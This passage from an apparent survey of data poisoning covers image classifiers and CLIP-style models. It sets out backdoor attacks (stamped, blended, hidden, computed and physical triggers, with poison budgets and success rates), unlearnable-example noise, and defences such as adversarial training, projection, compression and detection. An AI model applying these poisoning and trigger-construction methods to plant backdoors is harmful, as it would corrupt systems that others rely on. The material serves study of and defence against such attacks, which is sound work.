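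The noise also makes the model learn less from clean images. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with increasing amounts of noise. Bringing the attack's success below 15 per cent lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points, a large loss for protection against an attack that may not be present and would target only one image. In 2020 they nevertheless called strong differential privacy the only existing defence that even partly worked against their attack. Other ways of restraining training can have the same problem. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports a clear trade-off between accuracy and resistance to poisoning for a regularisation method, tested on backdoors with a stamped trigger.

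## Training images that teach the classifier a hidden trigger

Targeted poisoning requires new poisons for each picture the attacker wants misclassified, whereas one set of backdoor poisons works on every picture to which the attacker later adds the trigger, such as a small coloured square. Papers on backdoors call the attacker's chosen class the target class, so "target" in this section means a class, not a single picture.

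### How a pattern becomes a shortcut

Suppose the attacker stamps the same patch on pictures of cats, trucks and frogs and labels all of them "bird". The pictures have little in common apart from the patch and the label. Early in training the network gets all of them wrong, so they produce large gradients. The network can lower the loss on all of them by treating the patch as evidence for "bird", whereas treating one particular cat as a bird lowers the loss only for that picture and makes other cats harder to classify.

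A simplified network shows why clean accuracy survives. Let $\tau(x)$ be 1 if the patch is present in picture $x$ and 0 if not, and let the score for "bird" be $c(x)+v\,\tau(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the evidence from the rest of the picture and $v$ is the weight on the patch. If $x$ has the label "bird" and the network currently gives that label the probability $p$, a training step of size $\alpha$ changes $v$ by

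$$\Delta v=\alpha\,(1-p)\,\tau(x).$$

For a picture without the patch, $\tau(x)$ is 0, so the step does not change $v$, whatever the label. The tens of thousands of clean pictures therefore never train the network to ignore the patch, and $v$ does not affect their scores. When the attacker adds the patch to a picture of a truck, the network's answer changes to "bird" if $v$ exceeds the lead in score that "truck" had over "bird".

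Each training step raises $v$ in proportion to $1-p$. A stamped cat labeled "bird" starts with $p$ near 0, so each step raises $v$ by almost the full $\alpha$. A stamped picture of a real bird soon reaches a $p$ of about 0.99 from its content alone, after which each step raises $v$ by only $0.01\alpha$. An attacker who wants to keep the labels correct has to compensate for these smaller increases.

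### Stamped patches with changed labels

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a company that pays an outsider to train its network. The outsider is the attacker, who controls the whole training procedure but creates the backdoor by poisoning the data. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean picture. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91 per cent of the marked digits, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

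In a harder version, the network had to classify every marked digit as the next one up, such as a marked 3 as a 4. It did so for over 99 per cent of marked digits. A fixed bonus for one class, like $v$ above, could not produce this result, so the network must have combined the trigger with the digit's content.

The same group poisoned a traffic-sign detector with 8,612 training images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The detector classified between 90 and 94 per cent of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the unpoisoned detector's. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, which a careful buyer might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow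 note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

In a detector trained to misclassify every kind of sign that carried the trigger, some neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present. These neurons remained when a second user kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new classifier got 74.9 per cent of clean signs right but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger, while a classifier built without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared. When the attacker multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before publishing the network, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on signs with the trigger and to 68.3 per cent on clean signs.

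An attacker who controls the training set has no reason to limit the number of poisoned images, and Gu and colleagues describe 10 per cent of the MNIST data as a small share. The attack needs far less than that: *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) repeated it on CIFAR-10 without giving the attacker control over training, and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000.

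### Blending the trigger into the picture

A black-and-white patch in the corner is easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, instead mixed a whole-image pattern $k$, either a cartoon or random noise, into each picture $x$:

$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x .$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the pattern hard to notice, but the attack's success rate rises with $\alpha$. The attacker can therefore use a small value for the poisoned training images, which somebody may inspect, and a larger one at prediction time.

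Their attacker knows nothing about the network or the other training pictures and can only contribute some labelled photographs. The victim was a face recognition system with around 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. An attempt counted as a success only if the system gave the target person a probability above 0.85. With a blended pattern, 115 poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent. With a pair of purple sunglasses drawn onto the faces, 57 pictures were enough for a rate above 90 per cent, even when the sunglasses in the training pictures were only 20 per cent opaque.

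The 57 poisoned pictures were about 0.01 per cent of the data, but they made up something like a tenth of the pictures labelled with the target person's name, since the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 pictures. They also showed the wrong person, so a reviewer who knew the target's face could have removed them without noticing the sunglasses.

### Correct labels on pictures that are hard to learn

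An attacker can avoid wrong labels by stamping the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, but this failed when Tsipras and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. Even when they stamped a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. The network could recognise the birds without the patch, so $p$ in the formula above was already close to 1.

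Their solution was to damage the content of each picture before stamping it, so that $p$ stays low and the patch becomes the easiest thing to learn. They did this in two ways. One uses a generative network $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. The attacker finds lists $z_1$ and $z_2$ that reproduce a picture of the target class and a picture of some other class, and moves part of the way between them:

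$$x=G\big((1-\tau)z_1+\tau z_2\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1, not the earlier patch detector. The paper prints the two weights in the opposite order, but its example pictures match the order used here. With $\tau = 0.2$, the pictures still looked like their labels.

The other method computes an adversarial perturbation against a separately trained network $\theta$, and uses it on training data:

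$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(F(x',\theta),\,y\big).$$

The picture keeps its true label $y$, and the attacker then adds the trigger. Tsipras and colleagues limited the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, to 300. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, would change each value by about 5, but the changes can be uneven.

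With this second method and a fully visible patch, 75 poisoned pictures, or 0.15 per cent of the training set, gave a success rate above 50 per cent for half of the classes. When the patch changed each pixel value by only 16, 75 pictures were not enough, but 300 were. Random crops and flips during training made a patch in one corner almost useless. A patch repeated in all four corners still worked, and it worked better with crops and flips than without, perhaps because the harder task made the network rely more on the patch. As with blending, the attacker could train the backdoor with a faint trigger and activate it with a fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, the fully visible one almost always succeeded.

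Tsipras and colleagues found some direct support for this explanation by measuring the loss on poisoned pictures, with and without their triggers, throughout training. The loss was at least as low as on clean pictures when the trigger was present but stayed high when it was absent, so the network had never learned to recognise the poisoned pictures by their content. When the researchers poisoned every picture in the target class, the network misclassified all clean pictures of that class.

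Making pictures hard to recognise is not enough, however. Adversarial perturbations worked better than the generative network, and adding strong random noise to the pictures before stamping them made the attack fail. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a blurred or noisy picture contains little evidence for any class, so the network can fit it by associating the patch only weakly with the target class. At prediction time, though, the patch has to outweigh the evidence in a sharp picture of a truck. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, so the network can fit the picture only by giving the patch a large weight. The generative version can still work if the attacker poisons enough pictures. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a defence, reports success rates of 93 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 61 per cent on a dataset of clothing pictures when the attacker poisons a quarter of the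 target class.

### Leaving the trigger out of the training data

A label-consistent attack still shows the trigger to anyone who looks closely at the training pictures. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed it by adapting feature collision. The attacker takes a picture $s$ from the class they will later want misclassified, called the source class, and pastes the trigger on it to get $\tilde s$. They then alter a picture $t$ of the target class until its features match those of $\tilde s$:

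$$\min_z\ \|\phi(z)-\phi(\tilde s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-t\|_\infty<\varepsilon .$$

The victim receives only $z$, which looks like $t$ and has the right label. The attacker keeps the stamped picture $\tilde s$ until the attack.

One such poison would match only one source picture with the trigger in one place. To cover the whole source class, the attacker optimises many poisons together. At each step the algorithm draws new source pictures, pastes the trigger onto them at random positions, pairs each poison with a stamped picture near it in feature space, and moves the poison slightly closer to that picture. The poisons end up spread over the region of feature space that stamped source pictures occupy.

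Saha and colleagues tested the hidden-trigger attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, each with a source class and a target class. The victim froze a trained network and fitted a new final layer to separate the two classes, using 800 clean pictures of the target class and 100 poisons whose pixel values differed from the originals by at most 16. The trigger covered less than 2 per cent of the picture. Poisoning lowered accuracy on source-class pictures stamped with the trigger from 98.7 to 43.7 per cent, but accuracy on clean pictures only from 99.3 to 98.2 per cent. With the same number of poisons, stamping the trigger openly on training pictures and changing their labels, as in BadNets, lowered accuracy on stamped pictures only slightly further, to 42.4 per cent.

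The attack is easier when the classifier has only two classes to choose between. With 20 classes and 400 poisons, the trigger made the classifier label pictures of one source class as the target class 69 per cent of the time. When the trigger had to work on pictures from all the other classes, the rate was 31 per cent. Retraining more layers also weakened the attack because it changes the features, which is the same reason Poison Frogs failed. *Sleeper Agent*, by Souri, Fowl and colleagues, reports that the attack does not work at all on networks trained from scratch.

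Their own attack, presented in 2022, replaces feature collision with gradient matching, the objective that *Witches' Brew* used for a single picture. The attacker's loss is now an average over the source class $D_s$ with the trigger added,

$$A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\Big[\ell\big(F(x+\text{trigger},\,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big],$$

and the attacker perturbs pictures of the target class to match its gradient. Applied directly, this works poorly. Souri and colleagues made two additions. They poison the pictures whose own gradients are largest, since these move the weights most. They also stop several times during the calculation to retrain the surrogate network on the current poisons, because the victim will train on poisoned data and not on clean data. Together the two additions raised the success rate by more than 250 per cent.

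On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16 and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the attack had a success rate of 25 per cent with 50 altered pictures, 50 per cent with 100, 72 per cent with 250 and 85 per cent with 500. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. In these runs the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its initial weights. The results varied considerably with the pair of classes, partly because a large object can dominate the picture even with the trigger on it.

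### Computing the trigger from the target class

The attacks so far start from a trigger that the attacker picks freely, and spend their effort on the training pictures. Narcissus, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, computes the trigger. The attacker needs pictures of the target class and some unrelated pictures, but none of the victim's other classes. They train a surrogate on the unrelated pictures, adapt it to the target class and look for a single perturbation $\delta$ that makes target-class pictures look even more typical of their class to the surrogate:

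$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x\in\text{target class}}\ell\big(F(x+\delta,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

The attacker then adds $\delta$ to a few correctly labelled pictures. This gets around the small factor $1-p$ in a different way from label-consistent attacks. Training has to build up the weight of a random patch from zero, but $\delta$ already consists of features that a network uses to recognise the target class, so the poisoned pictures only have to strengthen its effect. Zeng and colleagues report that poisoning 0.05 per cent of the training set, which would be 25 pictures on CIFAR-10, is enough to move pictures from arbitrary classes into the target class.

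The attacker gives up the choice of trigger. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, object that the pattern is conspicuous on real objects, and that the paper presenting the attack describes its physical test in too little detail to judge.

The table compares these attacks. The budgets come from different papers with different success thresholds, so they are comparable only by order of magnitude.

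| Attack | What an inspector could see in the training data | What the attacker needs | Budget in the experiments above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a patch and wrong labels | the ability to add labelled pictures | about 75 pictures, CIFAR-10 |
| Blended | a faint pattern and wrong labels | the same | 115 faces in about 600,000 |
| Label-consistent | a faint patch, slight distortion | a network trained on similar pictures | 300 pictures, CIFAR-10 |
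| Hidden Trigger | slight noise | a copy of the victim's frozen network | 100 pictures beside 800 clean ones |
| Sleeper Agent | slight noise | training data and a surrogate network | 250 to 500 pictures, CIFAR-10 |
| Narcissus | a faint whole-image pattern | pictures of the target class and unrelated ones | 0.05 per cent of the training set |

### Triggers that differ from image to image

Every attack in the table uses one fixed pattern, so a defender who recovers that pattern from the trained network has found the backdoor. Several other attacks change the pixels differently in each picture. WaNet smoothly warps each picture, which shifts edges slightly without adding a foreign object. SSBA ("sample-specific backdoor attack") uses a network built for steganography (hiding messages) to embed a short string in each picture as faint noise. Both attacks change the labels.

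This kind of trigger is harder to learn from few examples. In comparisons on CIFAR-10 in *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026), SSBA succeeded 98 per cent of the time with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, but only 48 per cent with 0.5 per cent poisoned. BadNets reached 100 per cent at both poisoning rates.

Wang and colleagues asked where in the space of all pictures an attacker should place the triggered ones. Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean pictures at $x$, meaning how common pictures like $x$ are, $q(x)$ the density of triggered pictures, and $\rho$ the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned and relabelled. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that an ideal classifier trained on clean data gives the target class. Bayes' rule then fixes what an ideal classifier gives after training on the poisoned data:

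$$\mu_{\text{poisoned}}(x)=\mu(x)+\big(1-\mu(x)\big)\,\frac{\rho\,q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,q(x)} .$$

The fraction is the probability that a training picture like $x$ came from the attacker. Suppose $\rho=1$ per cent and the picture clearly does not belong to the target class, so that $\mu(x)=0$. If triggered and clean pictures are equally common near it, the poisoned classifier gives the target class a probability of only 1 per cent. If triggered pictures are 99 times as common, the probability is 50 per cent, and at 1,000 times it is 91 per cent. The attacker should therefore move triggered pictures to places where clean ones almost never occur, which also protects clean accuracy. The bright pixel in the always-dark corner of MNIST pictures does this with a trigger chosen by hand.

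The attack trains a small network, $\eta$, that computes a separate perturbation $\eta(x)$ for each picture $x$, changing no pixel value by more than 4. A second network estimates the ratio $p/q$. Because $q$ changes with the trigger, the algorithm has to alternate between the two networks for 150 rounds.

The payoff comes when the victim tries to clean the model. Fine-tuning on a small set of trustworthy pictures removes most backdoors, but these pictures produce few useful gradients in regions where clean pictures are rare. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with a clean set 2 per cent of the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10 the success rates before and after were:

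| Attack | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 → 0.2% | 100 → 0.0% | 100 → 5.3% |
| SSBA | 48.3 → 0.0% | 84.1 → 0.2% | 98.1 → 0.1% |
| Density-aware | 97.8 → 60.2% | 100 → 79.4% | 100 → 87.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack beats its strongest rival by 50 to 85 percentage points after fine-tuning, but the paper's results range from about 30 points on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, to nearly 100 on MNIST. The advantage also depends on the clean classifier that the attacker uses to design the trigger. With a very small one, the backdoor still worked before any defence, but its success rate after a simpler form of fine-tuning was 13 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the largest one tested. The attacker also has to be able to process each picture digitally before the classifier receives it, and the poisoned pictures still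 have wrong labels.

### Objects as triggers

An attacker in front of a camera can put on sunglasses but cannot add computed noise to the camera's output. The sticky note on the stop sign and the glasses that Chen and colleagues used were both physical triggers, and both needed wrong labels in the training data. Dao and colleagues tried to use a physical trigger with correct labels and training pictures in which the trigger never appears.

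No public dataset suited the purpose, so they took 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven accessories. They also took 2,000 pictures of cats, most with a tennis ball, a phone or a book, and added them to an existing collection of mammals. They assume the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's model and has photographs of the source person wearing the trigger. The attacker perturbs a few pictures of the target person using feature matching, MetaPoison or gradient matching. The victim then fine-tunes a pretrained network on them.

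Gradient matching was clearly the best of the three. With sunglasses as the trigger, 5 per cent of the target person's pictures poisoned and a bound of 16, it made the classifier mistake the source person for the target in 85 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the pair. At a bound of 8, the rate was 97 per cent for one pair and between 0 and 23 per cent for the other four. The tennis ball worked much less well. Even with 10 per cent of the target class poisoned and a bound of 16, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to only 10 to 36 per cent of the cats with a ball. Dao and colleagues think sunglasses work because they cover the eyes and nose, which a face recogniser depends on, whereas a ball beside a cat leaves the cat in full view.

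The one pair that was easy to attack was a special case, because the classifier already mistook that source person in sunglasses for the target 26 per cent of the time, even without added trigger pictures in the training set. This was probably because the target wore eyeglasses of a similar shape. Removing the target's pictures with strong trigger features made the attack much less successful. An attacker who can look through the training data could search for such coincidences and choose a trigger that exploits them.

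Physical triggers also go off by accident. Other objects, or other people wearing the trigger, sometimes made the classifier output the target person's label. Dao and colleagues regard this as a main limitation because an innocent user might report it, and they added a term to the attacker's loss to discourage these false activations. The experiments used ten volunteers, nine of them men and all of them Asian. They show that the attack is possible, but the success rates might be quite different in a company with thousands of employees.

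### Vision transformers

Most networks described so far are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and at each layer uses self-attention to compute how strongly each patch should influence every other patch. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that this difference affects where a trigger works. They trained each network with the trigger in one place, then moved it at prediction time. In a small convolutional network, moving the trigger a few pixels disabled it, and the success rate averaged over all positions was about 10 per cent. In a vision transformer trained with a faint trigger at the centre, the average over all 196 patches was about 80 per cent. With a trigger that replaced the pixels completely, it was 99 per cent.

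The comparison is somewhat uneven because the convolutional network was small and trained on CIFAR-10, while the transformer was pretrained and used ImageNet images. Liu and colleagues say that more advanced convolutional networks on large datasets showed the effect only to a very limited extent.

Their attack, PASTA, places the trigger at one of nine positions in each poisoned picture and optimises the trigger $t$ and the network's weights $\theta$ in turn. The weights minimise

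$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta,t)+\alpha_1L_{\text{attention}}(\theta,t),$$

where the last term penalises any difference between the network's attention on a picture with the trigger and on the same picture without it. The trigger minimises the last two terms plus a penalty on its own visibility. The attention term is there because earlier attacks on transformers drew the network's attention to the trigger, where a defender could see it on an attention map.

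PASTA's trigger worked in an arbitrary patch between 97.7 and almost 100 per cent of the time on four datasets, with 2 per cent of the data poisoned, or 1 per cent on ImageNet. An older attack, BadViT, also averaged over 99.8 per cent across all patches in Liu and colleagues' own measurements, although they present this ability as new. PASTA's advantage is that its trigger is fainter and hardly disturbs the attention maps. On ImageNet, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean pictures was 73.4 per cent, 4 points below that of a clean model.

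The attacker here trains the model and publishes it for others to download, as in BadNets, so these figures do not measure what someone could achieve by contributing only images. The same applies to the results for WaNet, which succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.7 per cent on ImageNet with a transformer.

### Image-text models used as classifiers

Some classifiers have never seen a class label. A model such as OpenAI's CLIP contains one network $g$ for pictures and another, $h$, for text, and learns from pictures with captions, mostly from the web. Training moves the output for each picture towards the output for its own caption and away from those for other captions. To use the model as a classifier, one writes a caption $c_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption lies closest to the picture:

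$$\arg\max_k\ \cos\big(g(x),\,h(c_k)\big).$$

An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting the trigger on assorted pictures and giving them false captions that mention the target class. A person inspecting the data could spot the wrong captions, which is also the main weakness of BadNets, but nobody checks millions of captions by hand. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis poisoned a collection of three million captioned pictures. Poisoning 300 of them, or 0.01 per cent, was enough to make the model misclassify pictures carrying a small patch, and poisoning as few as three made it misclassify one chosen picture.

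That share is far below the 0.15 per cent that worked for BadNets on CIFAR-10, but the number of pictures is not so different, at 300 compared with 75 for BadNets. This would make sense if clean pictures do little to weaken a trigger they never contain, but two experiments on such different models are weak evidence for a general rule.

BadCLIP, by Liang and colleagues (2023), also optimises the patch. It adjusts the pattern until pictures containing it already lie close to the target class's text and pictures in the model's embedding space, so the poisoned training has to change the model less. As with Narcissus, however, the attacker needs a model similar to the victim's and has to use whatever pattern the calculation produces.

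## Perturbing a whole dataset so that models learn little from it

An availability attack on a deep network aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. The attacker usually perturbs most or all of the training images and keeps their labels correct. In most of this research, the "attacker" is the owner of the images, who wants to publish them without letting strangers train a model on them. Papers often call the perturbed images "unlearnable examples".

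The attacker again faces a bilevel problem, but the outer part now covers all clean images instead of one target:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(F(x,\theta(\Delta)),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta(\Delta)$ again stands for the weights after training on the altered images, and every perturbation stays within the bound $\varepsilon$. The two best-known methods replace this with simpler problems that push the images in opposite directions: one lowers their loss and the other raises it.

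### Noise that makes images look already learned

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, compute noise that minimises the training loss (this is a different group from the one behind MetaPoison):

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \min_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

The algorithm alternates between training a surrogate network for a few steps and adjusting the noise on the pictures to lower the surrogate's loss, until the surrogate makes few errors on the altered pictures. The idea is that a picture with a loss near zero produces almost no gradient, so a network learns little from it.

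I doubt this is the full explanation, because the victim's network starts from random weights and first has to learn which noise goes with which label. The loss falls only after that, leaving little gradient for learning the actual content.

The noise can differ for every picture (sample-wise) or be the same for all pictures in a class (class-wise). Huang and colleagues altered all of CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8. A ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95 per cent to 19.9 per cent with sample-wise noise and 16.4 per cent with class-wise noise. On 100 ImageNet classes, class-wise noise lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 2.7 per cent. Class-wise noise is like a separate backdoor trigger for every class, present on all the training pictures and none of the test pictures. Even random class-wise noise worked, although a victim could avoid its effect by stopping training at about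 the 15th epoch.

### Noise that carries another class's features

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) raise the loss on each picture by adding an adversarial perturbation computed against a network already trained on clean data. Label-consistent backdoors use the same kind of perturbation, but in this attack the attacker perturbs every training picture and needs no trigger. In a class-targeted variant, the attacker assigns each class $y$ a wrong class $g(y)$ and minimises the loss for that wrong label. For example, the attacker might shift every picture of a dog towards the class "cat".

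With a bound of 8, the first version lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6 to 6.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy from 66.6 to 36.6 per cent, and the class-targeted variant lowered it to 1.5 per cent.

Accuracy below chance suggests that the network has learned something systematic but wrong. If dog pictures contain cat features and are labelled "dog", the network learns that cat features mean "dog" and then classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the victim networks confused the classes that the attack had paired. When they trained a network on the altered pictures with the labels that the attacker's network gave them, accuracy rose from 6.3 to 75.7 per cent. A victim cannot relabel the pictures this way without the attacker's network or clean data to train a similar one.

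Huang and colleagues had tried sample-wise error-maximising noise and reported that networks still learned well. They used 20 gradient steps per picture, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for random crops and flips, which may explain why their results differed. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) also reports that this poison does less damage when the victim trains for fewer epochs.

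### Why the network learns the noise

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what these methods have in common. They subtracted the clean pictures from the altered ones and fitted a linear classifier to the noise alone. It matched the noise to the right class 100 per cent of the time for error-minimising and class-targeted noise, and 91.5 per cent for untargeted error-maximising noise. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, a linear classifier fitted only 49.9 per cent of the training data. The noise is therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of its pixel values is enough to tell the classes apart. A network can learn this rule much more easily than it can learn to recognise the objects in the pictures.

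To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues made separable noise without using images or neural networks. They scattered random points around a different corner of a hypercube for each class, enlarged each coordinate into an 8-by-8 block of pixels, and scaled the result down until it was faint. On CIFAR-10, the noise took under three seconds to generate, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise, and lowered accuracy to 13.5 per cent.

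When Yu and colleagues left out the blocks, the victim's random crops and flips made the attack fail. This result complicates their conclusion that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack.

Perturbations can work without being linearly separable. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive noise, a generated pattern that requires no optimisation. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6 per cent of the noise, less than it fitted of the clean images, yet the noise cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8 per cent. A two-layer convolutional network can separate this noise, so the pattern may only need to be simple for the type of network under attack.

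A network trained on altered data can still learn useful features from the images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze the features of such networks and fitted a new final layer to 5,000 clean pictures. With error-maximising noise, the best result was 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 36 per cent for a network with random features. Class-wise error-minimising noise was better at preventing useful learning, with 34 per cent accuracy. A photo owner therefore can't conclude from the original network's low accuracy alone that it learned nothing useful from the pictures.

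### A small clean share restores most of the accuracy

These attacks need to alter a very large share of the training pictures. Yu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the pictures left clean, and compared them with networks trained on the clean pictures alone. The last row shows results for the fully altered datasets.

| Share left clean | Clean pictures only | With error-minimising pictures added | With error-maximising pictures added |
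|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 10% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| 0% | none | 19.9% | 6.3% |

Adding 45,000 altered pictures to 5,000 clean ones raised accuracy by less than three points. An attacker who controls 90 per cent of the training set therefore does surprisingly little damage, because others can still train a good classifier. The result is more useful to a photo owner, whose protected pictures contribute little to that classifier.

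Protection also works better when it covers a whole class. When Yu and colleagues put error-minimising noise on every picture in one CIFAR-10 class, the network recognised only 2.4 per cent of clean pictures from that class and 94.6 per cent of those from the other classes. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The classifier then correctly identified 16 per cent of clean photographs of those 50 people and 86 per cent of photographs of everyone else. But the same network still did fairly well at verifying whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned good facial features from photographs of the other 10,525 people.

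### Removing the effect of the noise

Adversarial training is the best-studied countermeasure. At each step, the victim perturbs a batch of images to raise the loss and trains on the result. The network has to give the same answer for every image within the victim's perturbation bound around a training image. If that bound is at least as large as the attacker's, the clean original is one of those images, so the network cannot rely on the attacker's noise, which the original lacks.

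Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, orthogonal projection. They fitted a linear classifier to the altered pictures, found perpendicular unit vectors $Q$ that span its weights, and removed those directions from every picture:

$$x_{\text{recovered}}=x-QQ^{\top}x .$$

This removes the features most useful to a linear classifier, which for class-wise noise are mostly the noise itself. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

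| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-maximising | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| One altered pixel per class | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |

Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 84 and 87 per cent on nine of the eleven altered datasets tested. The two exceptions included single-pixel changes of unlimited size, which a bound of 8 does not cover. The main drawback of adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy even on clean data, here by about seven points. Fowl and colleagues cite a much larger drop for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, from 76.1 to 47.9 per cent, so a victim with a large dataset might prefer another remedy. In their own tests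 on CIFAR-10, blurring, random noise and three common augmentations all left accuracy below 16 per cent, and differentially private training reached only 24.6 per cent.

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) applied simple operations such as JPEG compression and greyscale conversion to the training pictures. JPEG discards fine detail that people barely notice, including some of the noise. Greyscale merges the three colour values of each pixel, so noise that differs between colours partly cancels out. Across 12 attacks, their method restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.7 per cent on average, 38 points more than the best earlier preprocessing. The best operation depends on the surrogate that the attacker used, so a victim may have to try several. Liu and colleagues also tested stronger poisons designed to withstand compression, but these did not protect the data reliably.

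Victims can also rebuild each picture with a generative model. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which adds random noise to a picture and then removes it step by step. The noise masks the attacker's perturbation, and the model restores what a natural picture would probably contain. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) tries to remove the perturbation by passing pictures through a network that limits how much information it retains. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), such methods restore data well but are hard to use at scale because they need complex models and extra data.

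### Detecting an altered dataset

The noise is effective because simple models can fit it easily, and this can also reveal it. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes fitting a simple network to the whole dataset and checking how close the fit is. A linear classifier fits only 46.5 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 and 31.7 per cent of clean CIFAR-100, so a near-perfect fit is suspicious.

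This test evaluates a dataset as a whole and does not identify individual altered pictures. It may also miss some attacks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that several kinds of noise were linearly separable on their own but not after being added to pictures.

### Noise built to survive the countermeasures

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds the victim's adversarial training to the attacker's calculation:

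$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \min_{\Delta_i}\ \max_{\rho_i}\ \ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i+\rho_i,\theta),y_i\big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the perturbation that the victim would add during training, and both perturbations have bounds. The noise must therefore keep the loss low even after the victim has tried to raise it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues defeated this noise by changing the settings of adversarial training. They reached 87.1 per cent accuracy, almost exactly what the same training achieves on clean data.

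*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its altered images reached only 74.5 per cent accuracy, 21.5 per cent lower than training on the originals. The paper calls the resulting model largely unusable, but 74.5 per cent is far above what ordinary training reaches on most unlearnable datasets, and part of the drop may come from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy.

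The perturbations work less well when the victim starts from a pretrained network, which already has useful features and so relies less on the shortcut. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* points out that most methods assume training from scratch, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) studies the weakness of unlearnable examples against pretraining. Since many people now adapt existing models, results from randomly initialised networks probably overstate the protection. The data's owner also has to keep the unaltered originals private. *BridgePure* (2024) argues that even a limited leak of protected images paired with their originals can break the protection.

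### Protecting photographs from face recognition

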